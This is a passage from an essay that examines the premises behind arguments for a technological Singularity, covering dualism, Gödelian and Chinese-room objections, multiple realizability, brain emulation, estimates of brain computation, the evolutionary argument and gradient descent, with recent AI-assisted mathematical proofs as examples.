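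Electrical stimulation shows that healthy brain tissue also influences the mind. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield applied a current to the motor cortex of awake patients during surgery, their hands would move. Patients told him that he, not they, had caused the movement. Drugs provide chemical evidence. Byrne notes that most psychoactive drugs work by altering transmission at synapses.

Penfield was not convinced that the brain explains the mind. He never found a place where a current made a patient believe or decide something, and late in life he leaned towards dualism, the view that the mind is not physical. But a belief may involve many regions at once, which would make it hard to produce with a single electrode. And in 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported that stimulating the parietal cortex gave patients an urge to move. With a stronger current, some patients believed they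 had moved when their muscles had been inactive.

Dualists can accept all of this if they think of the brain as something like a radio, which distorts a programme when damaged but does not create it. The comparison is strained because brain damage can cause very specific losses. Some patients have more trouble with nouns than with verbs, whereas a broken radio may crackle or lose a station but will not drop only the nouns from the news. If the brain is a receiver that also handles nouns, verbs, new memories and the urge to move, it is hard to say which part of intelligence comes from outside.

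### Dualism

The form of dualism that threatens the premise is the one associated with René Descartes, in which a non-physical mind changes what the body does. In 1643, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him how an immaterial soul could move a body, and the question looks harder now that the physical steps by which the brain moves the body are known. For a soul to alter what someone says, some ion channel would have to open, or some packet of transmitter would have to empty, when the physical conditions alone would not have caused it. Nobody has observed this, although no recording of a whole human brain has been detailed enough to rule it out.

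Even Chalmers, who has sympathy for dualism about consciousness, finds little evidence for the Cartesian kind. If consciousness does help to cause behaviour, he sees little reason to think that a machine could not imitate its role, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled. Other dualists, who hold that consciousness is non-physical but has no effect on behaviour, can accept the argument for a Singularity as it stands, because on their view the physical brain alone produces the behaviour that intelligence tests measure.

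Advocates often support the premise with a historical analogy. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, a web supplement to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the vitalists, who doubted that ordinary matter could account for living things. Lord Kelvin, a leading nineteenth-century physicist, thought the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry". Biochemistry has since explained much of it. The analogy is good evidence about intelligence, because growth, reproduction and problem-solving are all things that systems do, and science has a strong record of explaining such abilities. It is weaker evidence about consciousness, where the puzzle is why there is any inner experience at all. The analogy is also selective, because it leaves out the mysteries that science hasn't solved.

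### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 proves that people are not machines. The theorem applies to any set of axioms and mechanical rules, F, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, which in effect states that F cannot prove G. Because F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and so G is true.

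Lucas reasoned that a machine that does mathematics is equivalent to some such F. The machine cannot prove its own G, but a human mathematician can see that G is true. He concluded that, for any machine proposed as a model of his mind, he could do something the machine could not. The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose later defended a more elaborate version of the argument.

The standard reply, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, is that the mathematician can prove only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, one must also know that F is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent F cannot prove this. If F captures everything a human mathematician can prove, then to outdo it the mathematician would need to know that all human mathematical reasoning is consistent, and nobody knows this.

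The doubt is reasonable, since Gottlob Frege spent years founding arithmetic on axioms that seemed to him to be plain logic, until Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 that they led to a contradiction. Lucas answered that people treat contradictions as mistakes and correct them. But a machine can also discard an axiom when it runs into a contradiction, and people who correct errors as they turn up still don't know that none are left.

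People have the same sort of blind spots. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley suggested the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this hardly shows that Lucas is less intelligent than everyone else.

Even if the Gödelian argument showed that the brain does not run an algorithm, machines could still overtake humans. Chalmers notes that a Singularity does not require AI to be a computer in the classical sense, and that Penrose himself regards the brain as a mechanical system that depends on unusual physics. If brains can exploit that physics, people might learn to build devices that exploit it too. Designing a better machine has also never required the ability to prove one's own Gödel sentence.

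### Quantum processes

Penrose needed a physical process that no algorithm can reproduce, and ordinary quantum mechanics does not supply one. A quantum computer can solve certain problems faster than a conventional computer, but a conventional computer could eventually compute the same functions. In the 1990s, Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the process he needed takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help give cells their shape. In their theory, the proteins enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines several configurations. A gravitational effect that is not part of known physics then makes the superposition collapse into one of those configurations. Penrose and Hameroff linked these collapses to moments of consciousness and took the outcomes to be non-computable.

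The main objection is that superpositions are fragile. When particles from the surroundings bump into a system, they destroy its superposition in a process called decoherence, which is why many quantum computers work at temperatures close to absolute zero. A brain is warm and wet, and the physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The theory needed something like 25 milliseconds, more than a hundred billion times longer.

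Hameroff and two co-authors replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model. Using assumptions they considered correct, they calculated decoherence times of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, still too short by a factor of at least 250, and suggested that shielding within the cell might make up the difference. The proposal is therefore not refuted, but it needs effective shielding, new gravitational physics and a way for collapses in microtubules to influence when neurons fire. The steps by which neurons signal can be explained without any of these.

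### Is computation in the eye of the observer?

Searle accepts that the brain is a physical system, and his objection to the claim that it computes doesn't rely on souls or exotic physics. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he separates the title question from whether the mind is a program and whether a computer can simulate the brain. To call something a digital computer is to treat some of its states as symbols, such as 0 and 1. Physics describes voltages and temperatures, but people decide which of them count as 0. As he writes in *The New York Review of Books*, "Syntax is not intrinsic to physics." If so, "the brain computes" is true only in the trivial sense in which it is true of nearly everything.

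The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a rock that warms up in the morning sun. Its temperature passes through four values, T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label the first and third "0" and the second and fourth "1", the rock goes through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, goes through the same sequence when its output feeds back into its input. If computation requires only a suitable labelling, the rock is a NOT gate.

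Most philosophers who defend the notion of computation reply that labelling is not enough. A real NOT gate would have output a 0 if its input had been a 1, and its input causes its output. The rock fails both tests. It would probably have cooled down if it had been at temperature T in the evening, and the sun, not its earlier temperature, made it warmer. A neuron passes both tests. It would not have fired if the transmitter had not arrived, and the transmitter's arrival helped cause it to fire.

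These stricter tests rule out absurd cases but do not fully answer Searle's question. According to the encyclopedia, every physical system still performs some computation even under them. Searle claims only that nobody has yet given "the brain is intrinsically a computer" a clear sense, not that nobody could. The argument for a Singularity does not depend on settling this question, because it can rely on simulation, which Searle explicitly leaves out of his case. For example, a simulation of the weather is useful for forecasting even if the atmosphere computes nothing.

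### Bodies and cultures

The last objection is that intelligence depends on more than the brain. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, argued that human skill rests on know-how that people acquire by having bodies and living among others, and that nobody could write this know-how down as rules. Chalmers replies that this counts against machines that follow explicit rules but leaves room for a mechanical brain that works another way, such as a network of simple connected units. Most of today's leading AI systems are such networks, so the part of the objection about rules is now much weaker.

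The point about culture has held up better. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died beside Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. They ate nardoo, a local plant, but did not prepare it in the way that made it safe to live on. Their brains were presumably as good as anyone's, but they lacked knowledge that no one person had worked out alone.

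Even arithmetic depends on more than the brain. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but most can with pencil and paper. McCulloch and Pitts made a mathematical version of the same observation when they remarked that their networks would equal a Turing machine only with a tape attached.

All this is a good reason to drop the words "in the brain", but not "physical", since hands, notebooks, teachers and libraries are physical too. It also changes the estimate of how much a machine would need, because a perfect copy of a newborn's brain, with no body to explore with and nobody to talk to, would not become an engineer. To match human intelligence, a machine needs some substitute for a human upbringing, perhaps from written records, perhaps from sensors and a robot body. Whether such substitutes are good enough is a practical question.

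### The weakest version that still works

The argument can therefore begin with the premise that everything that affects human intellectual performance does so through physical processes in the brain, the body or the surroundings, and that a computer could in principle simulate those processes closely enough to match the performance. It does not require that intelligence be identical with electrochemistry or that the brain be a computer. If Penrose turned out to be right about non-computable physics, one could replace "a computer" with "a machine that uses the same physics".

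This version is neutral about consciousness, and it would not be refuted if every existing theory of the brain turned out to be wrong in detail. It would be false if a soul affected behaviour in ways that no machine could imitate. It is also a weak claim, because "in principle" sets no limit on the computer's time or memory, so even a simulation that took a million years to produce a sentence would satisfy it.

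## Second premise: other materials can do what neurons do

The second premise is that machines made of other materials can match human intelligence. The first premise leaves this open, since some physical processes require a particular material, as rusting requires iron. People who accept the second premise think intelligence is more like keeping time, which springs, pendulums and quartz crystals can all do.

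### Functionalism and multiple realizability

Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, which consists of its causes, its effects on other mental states and the behaviour it leads to. Pain, for example, usually results from injury, causes distress and makes people pull away. If different physical systems can play the same role, mental states are multiply realizable.

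Hilary Putnam argued for both ideas in *Psychological Predicates* (1967). He rejected the theory that pain is a particular state of the brain. If it were, every creature that can feel pain, whether mammal, reptile, mollusc or alien, would have to be capable of the same physical and chemical state. Putnam thought this very unlikely. He added that a single counterexample would refute the general theory that every psychological state is a brain state. Hunger would be a counterexample if its chemistry differed between octopuses and mammals.

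Putnam proposed that mental states are like the states of a machine that follows a table. Take a ticket machine that charges two pounds and accepts only one-pound coins. In state A, a coin moves it to state B. In state B, a coin makes it print a ticket and return to A. State B is just whatever condition leads to a ticket when the next coin arrives, so an engineer could build the machine from gears or chips. Putnam's tables for people would be vastly larger and contain probabilities. He gave up this view, called functionalism, in the 1980s, but it remains one of the main theories of mind.

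The case for a Singularity requires only that a machine can have the same intellectual abilities as people, so functionalism doesn't have to be true of pain or hunger.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

A thought experiment from the 1980s makes this narrower claim more concrete. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a version of it in 1980, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers study one neuron in a living person's brain until they know how it responds to any pattern of incoming signals.
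2. They build an electronic device that responds in the same way, and swap it for the neuron.
3. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so they fire as before. The person therefore says and does what she would have done anyway.
4. The engineers repeat the procedure until they have replaced all of her roughly 86 billion neurons.
5. Her brain now contains no neurons, but she behaves as she always did. If she could design bridges before, she still can.

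Most of the difficulty is in the second step. Neurons also respond to hormones, grow new connections and exchange chemicals with the cells around them, and the device would have to reproduce every one of these effects that matters for behaviour. It wouldn't have to be perfect, since brains are noisy and people lose neurons without noticing. But success with one neuron would not guarantee success with all of them. A general anaesthetic changes each cell only a little, but the patient loses consciousness because so many cells are affected. Likewise, a flaw too small to matter in one device might be disastrous if all 86 billion neurons were replaced.

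Philosophers mostly argue about what the person would experience. Pylyshyn used the example to tease John Searle, whose view seemed to imply that she would keep talking normally while gradually ceasing to mean anything by it. Searle later accepted that this was possible. Both sides therefore assume that her behaviour would stay the same, which is all the second premise requires.

### The emulation argument

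Whole brain emulation would replace the entire brain at once, with a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Chalmers uses it to argue that human-level AI will exist:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

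He uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to be one, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. Emulating the brain would produce AI almost by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour and an emulation reproduces behaviour.

The remaining claim is that people will be able to emulate a brain. Chalmers supports this by saying that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that biologists keep improving their models. But no realistic computer could simulate every particle in a brain, so in practice emulation will work only if a model can leave out the details below some level, such as whole neurons or parts of neurons, and still get the behaviour right. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made this assumption explicit in their 2008 roadmap for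 brain emulation. Nobody knows yet which level is coarse enough to be practical to simulate and fine enough to reproduce the brain's behaviour.

When a critic objected that the brain might be too complex, Chalmers answered with a deliberately slow timetable. He expects good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century, allows another century for any remaining structure, and adds a third century for the body and its surroundings. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He also points out that copying a brain by brute force would require little understanding of how it thinks, because researchers could work that out afterwards by experimenting on the copy.

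Chalmers relies on emulation more than on his other argument, that evolution has already produced intelligence without foresight. Intelligence may have evolved on only a tiny fraction of planets. Anyone able to wonder about this must live on a planet where it did, so our existence is weak evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

### The Chinese room

In 1980, Searle published the best-known objection to thinking machines. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English and boxes of Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other shapes, which are excellent answers, though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than he does in the room, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

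Many critics reply that Searle is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and characters understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rulebook and leave the room, and he would still not understand Chinese. Others suggest a program that simulates each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle then imagines a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes laid out like those neurons, and argues that this system wouldn't understand Chinese either.

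Whichever side is right, the thought experiment does not undermine the second premise. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the room is intelligent in the behavioural sense that the argument uses. He also held that a machine without neurons could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

Searle's thought experiment does leave out speed. Suppose the rulebook were a modern language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, and Searle had to do one multiplication with each of them for every word. At one multiplication per second, each word would take him about 3,000 years. People may feel that nothing in the room could be intelligent partly because they picture a much smaller rulebook. The example also shows that a machine with the right organization can be useless if its parts are too slow.

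### Doubts about multiple realizability

The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro question whether minds are multiply realized nearly as often as Putnam supposed. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), they argue that two things count as different realizations only if they do the same job by relevantly different means. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one do not count, because they remove corks in the same way.

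Many famous examples fail this test. In experiments on newborn ferrets, researchers redirected signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the animals could still see, though less well than usual. This doesn't show sight in a new kind of tissue, because the rewired region developed an organization resembling that of normal visual cortex and worked to the extent that it did so.

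Godfrey-Smith argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* that even a functionalist can reject the usual claims about multiple realizability. Functionalists say that organization matters, but they don't have to describe it coarsely. If the relevant organization includes enough of what goes on inside living cells, very few other materials could have it.

These doubts rule out the common inference from clever octopuses to clever silicon chips, since octopus brains are also made of neurons. But Polger and Shapiro ask whether different physical systems share the same psychological kinds, and a machine can match a person's performance without sharing the person's psychology. A pocket calculator gets the same sums right as an accountant, probably by a quite different method.

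### Intelligence without consciousness

The same distinction applies to recent biological theories of consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that computation is not enough for consciousness, which depends on our nature as living organisms. He considers conscious AI unlikely on current trajectories, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems, which would leave more room for conscious machines.

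Seth could be entirely right and the second premise still be true, because his claim is about whether machines can be conscious and the premise is about what they can do. The two would conflict only if some intellectual task required consciousness. If Seth is right about current AI systems, they are probably not conscious, yet some of them now do research mathematics very well, a task that might have seemed to require consciousness.

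### Machines that do research mathematics

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the maximum is n raised to a power that approaches 1 as n increases. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture.

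The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. With this δ, the guaranteed number of pairs per point rises only about fivefold when the number of points rises by a factor of 10⁵⁰. But the exponent for Erdős's grid falls towards 1 as n grows, so for any fixed δ, n^(1+δ) eventually exceeds the number of pairs in the grid. The grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with much larger number systems, in which many more differences have length one, and used deep results from number theory to show that suitable systems exist.

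Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) credit the result to the model in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The model generated the mathematics in one shot, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation. The nine mathematicians checked, simplified and somewhat generalized the proof. OpenAI says it had not trained the general-purpose model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem in particular, though it did test the model on a collection of Erdős problems.

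The proof applied existing mathematical tools where specialists had not expected them to work. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Human mathematicians earn much of their reputations by applying existing tools in unexpected places, so the model's work can still be original even if the lack of new tools is a reason to doubt that the model was an unprecedented kind of genius.

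The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, posed in 2009, concerns quantum computers. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long random string of 0s and 1s by reading it T times. The probability that it answers yes is a polynomial in the string's bits, of degree at most 2T. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that every such polynomial, unless it is nearly constant, has at least one bit whose value makes a substantial difference. If they are right, an ordinary computer could read that bit, then the next influential one, until the remaining bits hardly mattered. It would need more readings than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more.

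PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved the conjecture. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. David Turturean and Jim Halverson led the effort, and the proof builds on earlier human work. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that he doesn't know how much the company's own software contributed compared with the model. He thinks people would very probably have found a proof themselves, given some more years.

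The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 after working on it with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof as correct. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the standard statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors.

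This proof was a joint effort. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge describes steering the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is therefore clearer evidence of what machines can do by themselves, although the Riemann hypothesis was by far the harder problem.

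None of these systems emulates a brain, so the second premise could be true even if emulation never works. But mathematics is only one part of intelligence, and an unusual one, because a computer can check the answers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that AI can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The results show that chips can do some of the most demanding work that human brains do, but not that they can do all of it.

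### What brain maps contain

Emulating a brain would reproduce all of its functions at once, and it begins with a wiring map, or connectome. To make one, researchers cut a brain into very thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

The FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain in October 2024. It contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and software has inferred from the images which transmitter each neuron probably uses. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons, followed in 2025. The largest such project in mice, by the MICrONS consortium, has mapped one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, roughly one five-hundredth of the brain. The map, published in April 2025, contains more than 200,000 cells and about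 half a billion synapses. The consortium had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons there while the mouse watched videos.

Researchers can predict a surprising amount from a map of this sort. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly connectome to build a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. It adds up its incoming signals, the total leaks away over time, and the neuron fires if the total reaches a threshold. When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, the model predicted which other neurons would respond, including those that make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Experiments on living flies confirmed many of the predictions. In the same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled part of the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from the connectome and set the remaining unknown quantities by training the network to detect motion.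 The activity of its simulated neurons agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

Predicting how a fly starts to feed is a long way from emulating a fly. Shiu's model had no hormones, learning or spontaneous activity, and it ignored differences in electrical behaviour between neurons. A connectome shows where the synapses are but does not directly show how strong they are or how they change with experience. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986. But when Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated its neurons one by one in 2023 and recorded how the others responded, the signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance.

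Size is the other obstacle. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, and images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, published in 2024, take up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, images of a whole brain would fill more than a billion one-terabyte drives.

### How much computation a brain performs

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ enormously, mainly because they answer different questions. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1997) started from the retina. He estimated how much computing a machine would need to do the retina's job, and multiplied by 100,000 because the brain is about that much larger. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared several methods. One of them counts signals at synapses. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 signals per second at each, and 1 to 100 operations per signal, the result lies between

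10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷

operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom asked instead what it would take to simulate the brain's internal processes, and their answer depends on the level of detail.

| Source | What the computer has to do | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | match the brain's performance | 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith | process the signals at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
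| Sandberg and Bostrom | simulate neurons that fire | 10¹⁸ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | simulate electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | simulate individual molecules | 10⁴³ |

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ are unlikely to be needed. The smaller estimates are relevant to AI in general, which only has to match what the brain achieves, whereas an emulation has to follow the brain's methods, including any that run inefficiently on a chip.

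### Energy and speed

The philosopher Paul Thagard, in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), argues against substrate independence, the idea that the material doesn't matter. Real information processing requires energy, and the amount depends on the material. He concludes that substrate independence cannot support claims about the feasibility of AI.

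Thagard is right that an argument about abstract organization leaves out speed and power use, which matter. A brain made of water pipes might have the correct structure and still be too slow and use too much power to be useful. But the second premise requires only one suitable alternative to neurons, and whether silicon is suitable depends on how fast it runs and how much power it uses.

Transistors can switch billions of times per second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times. Silicon does less well on energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second and uses up to 700 watts. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a machine with the brain's computing power would use about 35 times as much electricity as a brain. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁸ operations per second, the machine would need a thousand such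 chips and 700 kilowatts, which a data centre can easily supply. At 10²², a single emulation would need ten million chips and 7 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations.

Thagard's objection is therefore strong against detailed emulation and fairly weak against AI that works differently from the brain. It also counts against a literal version of the neuron-replacement story. Each neuron uses about a fifth of a billionth of a watt. If every replacement device used a millionth of a watt, the person's head would give off 86 kilowatts of heat, which would kill her. The same devices could run safely in a building with enough cooling.

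## Third premise: science and engineering will get there

Chips can already do some of the work that human brains do, including research mathematics. The third premise is that people will become able to build machines that match human intelligence across intellectual tasks generally. This doesn't follow from physics alone, because some physically possible things never become practical.

### From possible to affordable

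Kruel's antimatter bomb, from *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, shows how wide the gap can be. When half a gram of antimatter meets half a gram of ordinary matter, both turn entirely into energy:

E = mc² = 0.001 kg × (3 × 10⁸ m/s)² = 9 × 10¹³ joules.

This is somewhat more energy than the Hiroshima bomb released. Kruel cites a production time of two billion years for the antimatter. Producers would have to work 100 million times faster to make it in 20 years. They have little reason to try, because hardly anyone would pay for slightly more antimatter than laboratories make today.

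AI differs in that people will pay for a slightly better system as soon as it exists, so each improvement can help fund the next. That doesn't guarantee that the improvements will continue to human-level AI or stay affordable. Kruel points out that even the chips in mobile phones come from factories that cost billions of dollars.

Some advocates have treated success as certain. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, distinguish a strong position, that advanced AI is bound to transform society, from a weak one, that it probably will. They attribute the strong position to Vinge and Kurzweil. Vinge wrote in 1983 that the technical route to the Singularity could not yet be predicted and was not important. Kurzweil argues that each technology levels off but a successor takes over, so progress as a whole remains exponential. Even if he is right about technology as a whole, progress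 toward particular goals can stall. Airline passengers could cross the Atlantic faster in 1980, on Concorde, than in 2010. The third premise is much easier to defend as a claim about what is likely.

### The evolutionary argument

Besides his brain emulation argument for human-level AI, Chalmers argues that people should be able to repeat evolution's success much faster because they have foresight. Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

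Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, separate two versions of the argument. In one, engineers rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons between them, and that a very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. Squeezing a billion years of evolution into one year would then require

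10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷

operations per second. Their own range, which allows for cruder and more detailed models, runs from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶, and they concluded that even another century of hardware progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. Engineers could take shortcuts, since evolution spent much of its effort on things like immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the shortcuts would save a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

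The other version of the argument is that if a blind process found a design for intelligence, such designs can't be extremely hard to find, so engineers will probably find one too, without rerunning that process.

But we would observe that evolution had produced intelligence here even if it had done so on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, so our existence is weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Chalmers tries to meet such doubts by specifying that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", without extraordinary luck. This makes the argument clearer, but a sceptic can now deny that evolution did it without such luck.

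How much we can learn from our own existence depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. You know all this and learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. What is the probability that the coin landed heads?

According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails. The probability of heads is therefore 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101. The rival view adds the self-indication assumption, which says that your existence is already evidence for tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The two effects cancel, so the probability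 of heads is one half.

The evolutionary argument looks very strong under the self-indication assumption. A universe in which intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more people like us, so the assumption makes our existence overwhelming evidence that we live in one. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who reasons this way should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, even if the biological evidence favored the opposite conclusion by a trillion trillion to one. It is suspicious that the assumption can settle a biological question almost regardless of the biological evidence.

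Anyone who uses the self-sampling assumption alone has to look at the details of the evolutionary record. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved once on Earth, but not that anything like it evolved twice. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also developed large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows make tools too, and one crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolution therefore did not need extraordinary luck to get from the earliest nervous systems to fairly clever animals. It may have needed luck to produce nervous systems, or to get from clever animals to people.

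The timing of our arrival is also evidence. Physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that evolution had to pass through a few "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Robin Hanson compares this to picking several locks within an hour. Among people who succeed, the hardest locks all take about the same time, even if one of them would normally take a million years. The time left at the end is about as long as the gap between one hard lock and the next. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left out of some 5.5 billion, which suggests a handful of hard steps and not hundreds. With gaps that long, more than one hard step is unlikely to have fallen within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

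There may have been no hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that complex life appeared late because the Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for it. They don't claim to have refuted Carter, and *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends his model as the simplest explanation of why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere. All eight earlier lists of hard steps that Mills and colleagues compared include the origin of our own species, and the intelligence of crows and octopuses is weaker evidence about that step than about any other.

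The evolutionary argument is therefore only moderately good evidence for the third premise. But even if evolution needed extraordinary luck, engineers may not, because they can study working brains and train machines on what people have written.

### Learning by gradient descent

Chalmers listed four ways people might produce AI: brain emulation, artificial evolution, programming by hand, and machine learning. He doubted only that programming by hand would succeed. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, specifically gradient descent, which improves a neural network through a very large number of small adjustments.

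A model with one adjustable number, w, is enough to show how this works. It predicts y by multiplying x by w. Suppose w starts at 1, and the only training example is x = 2, y = 6.

1. The model predicts 1 × 2 = 2, so the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16.
2. Calculus gives the rate at which the error changes with w, which is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. Because this is negative, increasing w will reduce the error.
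3. The training program moves w a little way in that direction, here by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, so w becomes 1.8.
4. The prediction is now 3.6, and the squared error has dropped to 5.76. Further rounds bring w closer and closer to 3.

Nobody wrote the rule "multiply by three" into the program. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers and a far more complicated formula, but its training repeats the same steps. It first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Developers then give it tasks they can score, such as mathematics problems, and adjust the numbers to make successful answers more likely. Gradient descent calculates which way to adjust all the numbers at once to improve the results, whereas evolution relies on random changes, keeping the helpful ones.

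Developers therefore need to recognize good answers, or at least collect examples of them, but they don't need to know how to produce them. This is why the method doesn't require a copied brain or a theory of intelligence. It does require a suitable network and a lot of data and computing power, and even then success isn't guaranteed. The result may work well on the training examples but badly on anything unfamiliar.

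Ten years ago it was reasonable to think that something more would be necessary. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) accepted that useful AI could be developed without inspiration from the mind or brain, but argued that creativity, common sense and general reasoning were still hard to understand computationally, and that AI would benefit from reverse engineering the human solutions. Since then, researchers have made enormous progress on all three, mainly by training larger networks on more data and more tasks.

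### An attempted proof that learning cannot work

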